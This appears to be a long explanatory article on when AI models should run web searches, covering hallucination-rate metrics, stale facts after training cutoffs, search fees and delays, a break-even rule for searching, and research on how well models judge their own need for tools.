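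The firm's main measure of guessing, which it calls the hallucination rate, is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. The formula excludes correct answers, so a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, abstains on 30 and gets 10 wrong has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of the questions wrongly.

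In a September report on GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model, at maximum effort, gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly, despite the instruction to abstain. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, also at maximum effort, was 92%. The next month the firm removed test questions that had become too easy, so these rates are not comparable with later ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

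Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports the lowest hallucination rates as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort got the most answers right, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 70% of the questions it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. It knew fewer of the answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but was much better at declining to answer when it did not know.

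Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit systems that hand difficult questions to a search tool. That is plausible, but the test provides no search tool, and a model that guesses without one might search if it could. The test also has little to do with stale answers, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned information first published in 2025. A model could have a hallucination rate of 4% on the test and still confidently name the former chief executive of company X as the current one.

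### Why confidence misses a changed fact

A model's low confidence can show that it never learned a fact. Asked who runs a company founded after the cutoff, the model spreads its probability over many possible names, which a method that looks for low probability, high entropy or disagreement between samples can detect. But if the person running company X leaves after the cutoff, the model still gives their name a high probability. Every method based on the model's uncertainty returns the same result before and after the change, because the weights and the question are the same.

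Staleness therefore needs a separate judgement about how fast a fact changes. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in two answers about a football club: the city where it plays and the name of its head coach. Suppose also that this confidence was well calibrated at the cutoff, six months ago. Football clubs hardly ever move to another city, but assume that head coaches stay for 18 months on average and leave at a steady rate. The chance that an answer is still right is

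*c* × e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *c* is the confidence at the cutoff, *t* is the time since then, and *T* is the average time before the answer changes. For the city, *T* is so long that the chance is still about 95%. For the coach it is 0.95 × e^(−6/18), or about 68%.

If the system searches whenever stated confidence is below 90%, it will answer both questions from memory. If it applies the same threshold to the adjusted figure, it will search for the coach but not the city. The adjusted figure for the coach falls below 90% within a month of the cutoff. For a chief executive, who stays seven years on average, this takes about four and a half months. Every late-2026 model whose cutoff is listed in the first section is already further past its cutoff than that.

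The model can roughly estimate *T* from memory, because its training data includes the careers of thousands of coaches and executives, and typical lengths of service change much more slowly than the people in those jobs. The time *t* is harder to estimate, because the model may have learned the fact from pages much older than its cutoff. Some changes also don't happen at a steady rate. An elected president usually leaves on a date set years in advance, so a model that knows the electoral calendar should search around that date and can rely more on memory in between.

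A model's uncertainty is a weak sign that an answer may have changed. If a ministry has had four ministers in six years, the training data contains all four names, and the model may divide its probability among them. Pletenev and colleagues tested 11 open models on 200 questions with lasting answers and 200 with changing ones. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and whether the answer changes ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The relation would be weakest for a chief executive who had served for many years before leaving, because nearly all the old pages agree on the name.

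### Classifying questions by whether their answers change

Asking a model directly works much better. Pletenev and colleagues built EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from real users of an AI chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question as evergreen (its answer stays the same) or mutable (its answer changes). The researchers then gave each of 12 language models ten labelled examples and asked it to classify new questions. They scored the results with weighted F1, which falls when a model misses mutable questions or wrongly flags evergreen ones. Random guessing would score 0.637.

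At judging whether a question's answer changes, GPT-4.1 scored 0.807 and the best open model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875. EG-E5, a much smaller classifier that the researchers trained for this one task, scored 0.906. The language models had much of the knowledge needed to make this judgement, but the confidence of their answers reflected little of it. To identify these questions, a system has to ask the model directly whether the answer changes, or run a small classifier first.

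The classifier wrongly marked answers as changeable about twice as often as it wrongly marked them as fixed. It marked the area of Liechtenstein as changeable, for example, which would lead to a needless search. The opposite mistake could leave users with stale answers. It treated the most popular social network in the world and the number of books Stephen King has written as fixed facts. Superlatives caused errors in both directions, because questions about "the oldest currency" and "the most popular social network" have the same form, but their answers stay true for very different lengths of time.

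Some errors occur because the question does not contain all the information needed to classify it. A living actor may still make more films, while a dead actor's list of films is nearly always complete, so the correct classification depends on whether the actor is alive. The classifier also had trouble with questions about 2023 or 2024 because it did not have today's date. A system can easily supply the date, but finding out whether someone is still alive may itself require a search.

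Labelling answers only as mutable or immutable is also too coarse for deciding when to search. A country's population and a company's share price are both mutable, but after five months a model's remembered population figure is still close, while its remembered share price is useless. FreshQA separates fast-changing from slow-changing answers, but Pletenev and colleagues dropped that distinction when they used FreshQA to tune their classifier. A rule like the one for the football coach needs at least a rough estimate of how often the answer changes.

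A label predicting whether a question's answer changes over time cannot replace a measure of the model's confidence. When Pletenev and colleagues used the predicted label alone to tell Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its wrong ones, it did no better than chance on any of the six standard question collections. Most of the questions had lasting answers, and a model can easily get such questions wrong. Combining the label with an uncertainty estimate helped in many cases and hurt in some. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, it raised the score of one entropy measure from 56% to 70%, while on TriviaQA it lowered the score of another measure from 72% to 66%. Some of the reference answers were out of date, so these scores may well understate what the label adds in real use.

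In 2025, at least one commercial assistant seemed to take changeability into account when deciding whether to search. Pletenev and colleagues put the same 400 questions to GPT-4o through ChatGPT's website and recorded when it searched. Its searches had a correlation of 0.66 with the linguists' labels of changeability and 0.77 with the classifier's predictions. No measure of uncertainty had a correlation above 0.36. The uncertainty figures came from other models, though, so GPT-4o's own confidence may have played a larger part than this comparison suggests. OpenAI could have produced this behaviour through training or through a separate filter, and the results do not show which.

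Some changes can't be usefully predicted from how often they happen. Nicolás Maduro had governed Venezuela since 2013 when US forces captured him in January 2026, and an estimate based on his time in office would have given only a small chance of a new president in any six months. In such cases the best clue may be the user's question. Someone who asks why US forces captured Maduro assumes an event the model has no record of. If the event would have happened before the model's training cutoff, the user is probably mistaken. If it could have happened since, the lack of a record isn't evidence against it, and the model has reason to search.

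## What searching costs, and how often to do it

Whether a model should search depends on how likely its answer is to be wrong, what a search costs and what a correction is worth. In the football example, the model had a 32% chance of being wrong about the head coach and a 5% chance of being wrong about the city. Depending on the cost of a search and the value of a correction, the right choice could be to search for both, for the coach alone or for neither.

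Searching adds a fee, more text for the model to process, a delay, and load on search services that many customers share. There is also a risk that the results turn a right answer into a wrong one. The fee is the easiest of these drawbacks to look up, but often not the largest.

### Fees and extra text

Companies that sell developers access to their models publish their search prices. OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Web search tool* both list $10 per 1,000 searches. Google charges $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free searches a month, and Moonshot AI's *Product Pricing* lists $5 per 1,000. A provider's own cost may be lower than these retail prices. When Anthropic began selling search to developers in May 2025, the software developer Willison presumed in *Introducing web search on the Anthropic API* that the tool used Brave's search engine. He noted that Brave was charging its own customers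 $3 to $9 per 1,000.

Google has changed both what it charges for and how much. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2024), in *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search*, announced a price of $35 per 1,000 questions answered with search. A reply to Nishita_Vaid in *Gemini API Grounding*, a thread on Google's developer forum, said the charge was the same however many searches the model ran for one answer. Google now charges 1.4 cents for every search, so an answer that takes three searches costs 4.2 cents instead of 3.5. In *Gemini 3.x Search Grounding*, another thread on the forum, a developer reported that fewer than 500 prompts had caused well over 5,000 searches, which would cost more than 14 cents per prompt once the free allowance ran out.

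The model also has to process the text a search returns, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI charge for that text on top of the search fee. Anthropic's sample response lists 6,039 input tokens for a single search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. OpenAI bills a flat 8,000 tokens per search for two older small models, which is a reasonable guess at a typical amount. Those 8,000 tokens would cost 6.4 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra (at $8 per million input tokens), more than six times the search fee, and 1.6 cents on the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (at $2 per million). Including the fee, one search comes to 7.4 cents on Astra and 2.6 cents on Sol.

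This difference is a reason to give simple lookups to cheaper models, which were nearly as accurate as more expensive ones in Braintrust's test once they could search. The test did not include Sol and Astra, but if the same is true of them, a provider would lose little accuracy by using Sol for such questions.

The cost of processing search results adds up quickly when a model searches repeatedly. Anthropic counts the results as input both while Claude keeps searching and in later turns of the conversation. If each search returns 6,000 tokens and the model reprocesses all earlier results after every new search, three searches add 36,000 tokens (6,000 + 12,000 + 18,000) and ten add 330,000. Anthropic says a single-fact question typically takes one to three searches, while research that compares several things can take ten or more.

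Providers offer some ways to reduce these costs. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal rate when GPT-6.2 Astra reuses text it has recently processed and stored, although storing the text costs a quarter more than reading it without storing it. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write and run a short program that picks out the relevant parts of the results, so the rest never enters the model's input. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of text from the results, but according to its guide, the setting does not fix an exact number of tokens.

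### Delay and load

Published figures for delay are much rougher than those for price. OpenAI says an ordinary search usually takes a few seconds, while deep research, its mode for long reports, may take minutes or more. OpenAI's *Deep research* puts the upper end at tens of minutes. Agentic search falls in between, and its time depends on how many rounds the model runs and, as OpenAI notes, on how much reasoning the developer asks for.

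Getting more text from each search may also take longer, but the evidence is limited. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a small independent project, found that OpenAI's "high" setting took about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long in one set of trials. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* describes another set, in which "high" was slower than "low" in two runs and faster in the third.

A few seconds of waiting can cost a user more than the search fee. If they value their time at $30 an hour, a three-second wait costs them 2.5 cents. For a report that runs overnight, the wait costs nothing. Deciding whether to search also takes time, but it can take much less than the search itself. Chen and colleagues' early confidence estimate took 0.3 seconds.

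The load on shared search services leads to usage limits but is rarely reflected in prices. Anthropic slows down searches in batch jobs, where a developer submits many requests for later processing, to protect shared capacity. When a customer exceeds the search limit, the request still returns a success code, and the error appears only inside the response. An application that checks only the code could therefore show the user an answer from the model's memory without detecting that the search failed. Anthropic does not bill for failed searches.

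OpenAI lets developers restrict its web search tool to pages it has already stored or indexed, so that nothing is fetched live. This presumably reduces traffic to websites, but a stored page may be out of date. OpenAI illustrates the setting with the question of when the Eiffel Tower opened, for which an old copy of a page is as good as a new one. If the question were who runs a company, an old copy might name a former chief executive.

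### The break-even rule

A search is worth running when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

*p* × *c* × *V* > *F* + *D* + (1 − *p*) × *h* × *H*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the answer from memory is wrong, *c* is the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer, and *V* is the value of the correction. On the right, *F* is the fee, including the charge for the extra text, and *D* is the loss from the delay. The last term is the expected harm, which is the chance that the answer from memory was right, times the chance *h* that the search spoils a right answer, times the damage *H* when it does.

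Suppose a search costs 2 cents in total, a correction is worth 50 cents, and searching always works and never does harm. The rule then reduces to *p* > 2/50, so the model should search whenever the chance of an error is above 4%. It should therefore look up both the football coach and the city. If a correction were worth $10, as it might be for a tax deadline, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and the model should search for almost everything.

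Real searches don't always work. When the models searched in Kale's test on fixed facts, described in the previous section, they corrected about two-thirds of their wrong answers (295 of 438 for GPT-5-mini and 246 of 363 for Claude Haiku 4.5). Searching also turned 33 of GPT-5-mini's 243 right answers (14%) and 26 of Claude's 244 (11%) into wrong ones.

If we use Claude's rates and assume that a spoiled answer does as much harm as a correction does good, the threshold rises from 4% to 19%. Most of the increase comes from the spoiled answers. Even if searching were free and instant, the threshold would be 14%, because below that level a search would spoil more answers than it corrected. When the stakes are higher, so that *V* and *H* both grow, the fee matters less, but the threshold still never falls below 14%. On these figures, getting models to handle search results better would do more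 to justify frequent searching than eliminating the fee.

These spoilage rates may be too high, because some answers counted as spoiled may have been correct but failed Kale's exact text match. If search spoils only 2% of right answers, the threshold in the same example is about 9%.

The question about the football coach has a 32% chance of error, so it is worth a search under any of these assumptions. The question about the city is worth one only if searching never turns a right answer into a wrong one. For the chief executives from the first section, the chance of error is 15% five months after the cutoff. That is above a threshold of 9% but below one of 19%, so whether to search depends on how often searching spoils a right answer. This probably happens rarely for such questions, since a company's own website and most recent news reports will give the same name.

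Kale also calculated the search fees per answer that search improved. On the fixed facts, he reports 3.4 cents for GPT-5-mini and 2.2 cents for Claude Haiku 4.5, and concludes that Claude was considerably more cost-efficient. But his own counts give about 3 cents for both models, since GPT-5-mini spent $8.44 to correct 295 answers and Claude spent $7.38 to correct 246. On 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, the counts give 1.8 cents per correct answer for GPT-5-mini and 1.5 for Claude. All these figures leave out the cost of the extra text, which measures such as Tokens Per Correctness are meant to include.

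Each further correction costs more as a system searches more often, so the next one may cost more than the average of 3 cents. The first searches a system adds are usually for the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly from memory. Later searches include more questions that it would have answered correctly anyway.

### A million questions

If a provider receives a million questions and each search costs one cent, searching every time costs $10,000. In this invented example, 10% of the questions need a search, meaning that the model would get them wrong from memory and a search would correct them.

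Now the provider adds a filter that flags 90% of the questions that need a search, but also 20% of those that don't. The provider runs 90,000 useful searches and 180,000 needless ones, 270,000 in total, for $2,700. The filter misses 10,000 questions that needed a search. A less strict filter could flag 99% of the questions that need a search and 50% of those that don't.

| Policy | Searches | Cost | Missed searches | Cost of each extra correction |
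|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | $0 | 100,000 | – |
| Strict filter | 270,000 | $2,700 | 10,000 | 3 cents |
| Looser filter | 549,000 | $5,490 | 1,000 | 31 cents |
| Always search | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 0 | $4.51 |

The last column compares each policy with the one above it. Moving from the strict filter to the looser one costs another $2,790 and corrects another 9,000 answers, or 31 cents per correction. Searching every time would cost another $4,510 to correct the last 1,000 answers. If a correction is worth 50 cents, the looser filter is the best of the four policies.

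The strict filter costs half as much as the looser one, but users would get 9,000 more wrong answers. A provider that looked only at its total bill might still prefer it. Whether to filter at all also depends on how well the filter works. A provider that had only the strict filter could drop it and search every time, which would cost 73 cents for each extra correction. That would be the better choice if a correction were worth a dollar.

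Searching every time instead of using the looser filter adds 450,000 needless searches. Besides the added fees, users would wait 375 more hours at three seconds per search. If searching turns more than one in 450 right answers wrong, those extra searches create more errors than the 1,000 that searching every time removes. With Kale's models, searching turned more than one in ten right answers wrong. Even if nearly all of those cases were grading problems, searching every time could still make this provider's answers less accurate.

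### Who decides whether to search

The setting closest to the break-even rule was Google's dynamic retrieval, which it offered to developers in 2024. Gemini gave each prompt a score from 0 to 1 for how much it would benefit from a search, and the system searched if the score reached a threshold that the developer had set. Google published some sample scores:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Write a poem about peonies | 0.13 |
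| Suggest a toy for a two-year-old | 0.36 |
| Give a recipe for an Asian-inspired guacamole | 0.55 |
| Who won the latest Formula 1 grand prix? | 0.97 |

The default threshold was 0.3, so a request for a toy would have triggered a search, even though Google commented that this prompt doesn't need one. Google advised developers to collect typical questions from their users, sort them by score and pick a suitable threshold. The system searched every time if a developer set the threshold to 0 or never turned on dynamic retrieval.

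To apply the break-even rule, a developer would have had to measure how often searching helped at each score. Google did not present the score as a probability, and it was not the rule's *p*, the chance that a search would correct the answer. The request for a poem about peonies scored 0.13, but such a poem hardly has a 13% chance of needing correction. If the score had been that chance, a threshold of 0.3 would have made sense at the launch price of 3.5 cents for corrections worth about 12 cents.

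Google now calls this method a legacy approach for Gemini 1.5, its 2024 models. With current models, the developer no longer has a number to adjust, but switches search on and Gemini decides whether a search can improve the response. OpenAI also leaves the choice to the model in its main interface for developers. In a small check of that interface, Agent Ecosystem Testing found that the model answered questions about fixed facts and trivial arithmetic without searching in all three runs.

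Anthropic gives the most detail about what should trigger a search. Claude is meant to search for recent events, current prices and scores, and people, organisations and products that may have changed, and when a user asks it to. It is meant to answer directly when a question concerns established facts, mathematics or text already in the conversation. This is close to sorting questions by whether their answers change, as Pletenev and colleagues did. Anthropic's sample response doesn't quite fit this description, because it shows Claude searching for Claude Shannon's date of birth, which is an established fact. But the sample is there to show developers the format, so it is weak evidence of how Claude behaves.

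Developers can instruct Claude to search more readily or to prefer answering directly. A written instruction has no exact threshold, so a developer would have to test how much it changed the number of searches. Model makers can also penalise each search during training to discourage searching.

Some systems don't let the model decide whether to search. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, offers a search model that always searches the web before answering. This prevents missed searches, but the model also searches when it is given a greeting or simple arithmetic. OpenAI tells developers to move to its newer interface if they want the model to decide.

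In a chatbot, the user may also control whether the model can search. In April 2026, Mistral's *Browse the web with le Chat* described search as on by default in new conversations and used when needed. By November, Mistral's *Search the web*, a guide to its Work assistant, told users to enable search from a menu, after which the assistant would use it for questions that needed current information. If users have to switch search on, they have to suspect that an answer may be out of date before the model can search.

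### Caps and tiers

Capping the number of searches limits the cost of a single answer. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum per turn, and failed searches count towards it. If Claude tries to exceed the cap, it gets an error instead of results. A cap of one might be enough to find the name of a chief executive, but it would lead to worse answers on questions that draw on several articles, as the one-search limit did on LiveNewsBench.

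OpenAI instead caps the total amount of text that searches can return. Developers can remove the standard limit for long research tasks that might otherwise stop early, but OpenAI advises doing so selectively because it can increase delay and cost. Separately, the space available for web search is limited to 128,000 tokens, even on models that can take in more. Filling that space once on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about a dollar.

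A cap on searches controls the bill but doesn't prevent missed searches, because it can only reduce how often a model searches.

According to Google's documentation, developers on its free tier can't use Google Search with most models through the API, the interface that lets their software call the model. Their applications therefore answer without searching the web when they use those models, unless the developers connect another search tool. Paying developers get the 5,000 free searches a month.

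That difference in who can use the tool doesn't show that a chatbot searches less often for people who don't pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral don't describe any such policy for their chatbots in their guides to web search. A fair test would have to put the same questions to free and paid accounts on the same day. Even then, the free account might use a different model, which could by itself explain a difference in searching.

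Google said it gave developers the dynamic retrieval threshold to help manage delay, quality and cost. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, then product managers at Google, wrote that searching when a query doesn't need it adds cost and delay. They were referring to developers' bills, not Google's own spending on its chatbot.

A provider earns revenue from each search when developers pay per search, but each search is an expense when the user has a free account or a flat monthly subscription. On those plans, the provider has a financial reason to make its chatbot search less than would be best for users, who bear most of the harm from a wrong answer. It also has a reason not to, since people may abandon an assistant that gives them old news. A missed search isn't enough to tell whether the provider limited searching to save money, because an overconfident model makes the same mistake.

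## Testing whether each search was worth making

To apply the break-even rule, a provider has to know how searching changes individual answers. Average scores can hide this because the answers that search corrects and the ones it makes worse cancel out. Researchers have therefore started to compare the answers to each question with and without search.

### Need and utility

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran every question under three conditions: the model had no search tool, had to use one, or could choose whether to use it. Comparing the no-tool and forced-tool answers shows how searching affects the answer to each question. The free-choice run shows whether the model searched when it should have.

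Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. Call the score without the tool *s*₀ and the score with a forced search *s*₁. The model needs the tool if *s*₀ is below an acceptable level, which the researchers set at 0.9 for long answers. The utility of the search is

*u* = *s*₁ − *s*₀.

The maximum score is 1, so *u* can't be more than 1 − *s*₀, and a search can add a lot only when the model does badly without it. If a model scores 0.95 on its own, even a perfect search can add only 0.05, while a bad one can lower its score by up to 0.95. If it scores 0.2, a search can add up to 0.8, but it may add nothing if the results are useless.

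Suppose company X has replaced its chief executive and the model would give the old name without searching. Then *s*₀ is 0, *s*₁ is 1 if the search succeeds, and the utility is 1. If the chief executive hasn't changed, both scores are 1 and the search was needless. Utility can also be negative, a case missing from the table of four outcomes in the first section.

The main test used 500 names from real ChatGPT conversations. They ranged from the familiar, such as "National Guards", to the obscure, such as "CDA01", which is part of a product code for an electrical sensor. Only 262 had a Wikipedia page. The researchers asked each model to write a paragraph about each name. GPT-4o then split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share of claims that were correct. A refusal contains no claims and scored 0, the same as a paragraph in which every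 claim was wrong.

| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice (share searched) | Ideal choice (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
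| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was usefully choosing when to search. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it, so search seems to have made almost no difference on average. But under ideal choice, which takes the better of the two answers for each name, it scored 0.94. Helpful searches therefore raised its average by 0.09, and harmful ones lowered it by 0.08.

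When GPT-5.5 could choose, it searched for 32% of the names and still scored 0.85, about what it would have scored by picking that many names at random. GPT-OSS-120B chose much better, and its main fault was searching too little. Searching for a random 30% of names would have raised its score from 0.61 to about 0.655, but its own choices raised it to 0.72. That was nearly three-quarters of the gain from always searching, and it took less than a third as many searches.

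Ideal choice picks the better of two finished answers in hindsight, so no real system could match it. Part of the difference between the two answers is also luck. Suppose search had no effect, but a model's two answers about each name scored 0.8 and 0.9 by chance, with either answer equally likely to score higher. Each condition would average 0.85, but always picking the better answer would give 0.90. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, so some of its 0.09 gap is probably luck.

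Wu and colleagues also did not choose the names for being recent. For events after a model's cutoff, *s*₀ would usually be close to 0 and most searches would help, as they did on LiveNewsBench. The test is more informative about ordinary questions, where the model often already knows the answer and a search can do harm.

### When a search makes the answer worse

For GPT-OSS-120B, Wu and colleagues sorted the scores into low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (from 0.9) bands. Without search, 350 of the 500 answers fell below the high band, so by their definition the model needed help with those questions. Forcing a search moved 154 of these answers (44%) to a higher band, left 188 in the same band and moved 8 down. Of the 150 answers already in the high band, 48 (32%) dropped out of it.

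The 32% figure probably overstates the harm. A drop from 0.95 to 0.85 counts the same as a drop to 0.5, and answers in the high band can't move to a higher one. Some of them also reached it by luck and might have scored lower on a second attempt even without search.

Some of the harm was real, though. When the researchers asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B without search described the colour and scored 1. With search, it got results about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the teams and scored 0.58. Among other mistakes, it reversed the old and new names of Coventry's stadium. The search results had led the model to a harder subject, and it had only short extracts to work from.

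Wu and colleagues also used 314 short factual questions, such as which country produces Da Hong Pao tea. GPT-5.5 got 65% right without search and 57% with a forced search. Choosing the better option for each question would have given 76%, with searches on only 11% of the questions. Each answer is either right or wrong, so search must have corrected 11% of all the answers (31% of the wrong ones) and spoiled 19% (29% of the right ones). At those rates, even a free search would be worth making only if the answer from memory had at least about an even chance of being wrong.

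That result may not apply to GPT-5.5 in ordinary use. The researchers limited each answer to 512 tokens, which they say may understate the value of tools for models that reason at length. The search tool also returned extracts instead of full pages. On the same questions, GPT-OSS-120B doubled its score from 38% to 76%, and search spoiled only about 3% of all its answers.

GPT-OSS-120B also did worse with search on another set of 500 real user questions, such as how Walmart matches its workers' pension savings. Forcing it to search lowered its score from 0.53 to 0.45. The utility of a search depends on the model, the tool and the kind of question, so a provider can't measure it once and apply the figure everywhere.

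Even a tool that is always right doesn't help a model that can't use it correctly. Wu and colleagues gave the models a calculator and asked for the squares of numbers with up to 40 digits. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 11% to 100%. Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator on all 1,000 problems and got every one wrong.

### How well models choose

The researchers repeated the test on the 500 names with Perplexity's search engine instead of Google's. The table compares GPT-OSS-120B's decisions about whether to search with the effect a search would have had on its answers.

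| | Search would have improved the answer | Search would not have improved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model searched** | 79 | 65 |
| **Model did not search** | 94 | 262 |

Of the model's 144 searches, 65 (45%) did not help. It also failed to make 94 of the 173 searches that would have helped. Its choices were still better than chance, since 55% of its searches helped, while only 35% of randomly chosen searches would have.

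Asking a model whether it needs help is an unreliable substitute. The answers changed with small changes in the wording. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied cutoff dates, used a stricter definition of need in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They asked each question ten times without a tool and counted a search as needed if any of the ten answers was wrong. This rules out most lucky guesses, but it also counts a search as needed for many questions that the model usually gets right. A model with a 93% chance of answering correctly each time has about an even chance of getting all ten right (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

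They tested four small open models on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Qwen3-8B needed to search on 215 questions but did so on only 69. It also searched on 108 of the 602 questions where it didn't need to. Its decision whether to search therefore didn't match its need on 31% of the questions. Across the four models, this rate ranged from 31% to 42%.

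Qwen3-8B needed to search on only 26% of the questions, so if it had never searched, it would have made the wrong choice on only those. All four models would have made fewer wrong choices by never searching than they actually did. Never searching still isn't necessarily a good policy, because this count treats a missed search and a needless one as equally bad, and a missed search usually harms the user more.

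### Predicting need from inside the model

A model may contain better information about whether it needs the tool than its answers or choices reveal. As the model processes a question, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Wu and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict whether the model needed the tool from the last layer's hidden state at the final token. The training labels came from the runs without the tool. They trained the predictor on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every question.

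For most of the open models, the predictor was more accurate than the model's own reports about when it needed to search. The predictor learns from the model's actual successes and failures, whereas the model's report is a verbal estimate that depends on how the question is asked.

The researchers also scored the predictor the way Chen and colleagues scored their early confidence estimate, so guessing would get 50%. On the 500 names, it scored 78% for GPT-OSS-120B and 80% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only about 55% for Mistral, which was not clearly better than chance.

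A second predictor, trained to recognise searches that would improve the answer, did worse than the first for five of the six open models on this task. It scored 69% for GPT-OSS-120B and 68% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Whether a model needs to search depends only on the model and the question, and the hidden state carries information about both. Whether the search improves the answer also depends on what the search engine returns and how the model uses it. Before the search, the hidden state doesn't indicate whether the top result for "Sky Blue" will be a colour or a football club. Adding a description of the tool to the model's input didn't consistently help.

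When GPT-OSS-120B searched only when the need predictor indicated it should, it scored 0.76 on the names, up from 0.72 when it decided for itself. That matched its score when always searching, with 28% fewer searches. But on the real user questions, where search tended to hurt this model, using the predictor lowered its score from 0.57 to 0.50. Because the model was often wrong, the predictor triggered more searches, which made its answers worse.

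The predictor also did better than most models' own choices when the researchers limited the number of searches. With searches allowed on 40% of the names, it raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71. Part of that advantage comes from the test's design. The predictor ranked all 500 names before using any searches, which an assistant can't do with questions that users haven't asked yet. The comparison used the model's own searches in order until they ran out.

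Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report much higher accuracy for a similar predictor, between 89% and 96% on the same kind of measure across six open models. Their test was probably easier, because it included deliberately easy and hard tasks, such as naming the capital of France or looking up an entity the researchers had invented. A predictor can do well on such tasks by recognising obvious cases. Real questions include more doubtful cases, and for most of the models, the predictor scored lowest on tasks of medium difficulty.

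Their comparison with written instructions is more useful. Telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly saved about half a call per task, but accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points on average because the models also skipped calls they needed. The researchers then let the predictor choose each answer's opening sentence, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or one saying the model needed a tool. This saved about as many calls but lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

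Both research teams conclude that models have information about whether they need to search but fail to act on it. Cheng and colleagues found that in most cases where a model's choice went against its need, a predictor trained on the model's hidden states had judged the need correctly. This only partly supports the conclusion, because a trained predictor can extract information that the model itself never uses, and on TruthfulQA that information was fairly weak. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B follow the predictor on new questions, mismatches between choice and need fell from 30% to 20%, which was also better than never searching.

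Like the confidence methods, these predictors could not detect that company X has a new chief executive. A predictor could learn from recent examples that questions about chief executives often need a search, but it would need training questions whose answers had changed since the model's training cutoff. The names, misconceptions and invented entities in these tests were not chosen because their answers had changed.

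### Questions with no answer to find

Some searches are needless because no page contains the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University (2026), uses a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The right response to all three kinds is to abstain, which in this test includes asking for clarification or explaining the problem.

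The researchers tested nine models with and without search, mostly over a copy of Wikipedia. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, models correctly abstained 47.7% of the time with search, down from 54.7% without it. If these averages held elsewhere, search would reduce correct responses overall only if about two-thirds or more of the questions were unanswerable.

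One small model accounts for most of the drop in correct abstentions. Hermes3-3B abstained correctly on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search but only 27.5% with it. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. Even that small loss is uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini classified which responses were abstentions, and its labels matched a human annotator's on only 84 of 100 responses.

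When a question has no answer, search results contain plenty of material for a wrong one and little sign that the model should abstain. For example, people write about the capital of Georgia far more often than they point out that "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous. Only 13–22% of the pages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models abstained correctly less than 20% of the time when every retrieved page suggested an answer, compared with about 90% of the time or more when every page pointed to the problem.

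With search, six of the models abstained correctly 50.2% of the time. When the researchers told them that abstaining was acceptable, the rate rose to 60.2%, which more than made up for the drop caused by search, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. The models could therefore abstain more often, but they tended to answer under the ordinary instructions.

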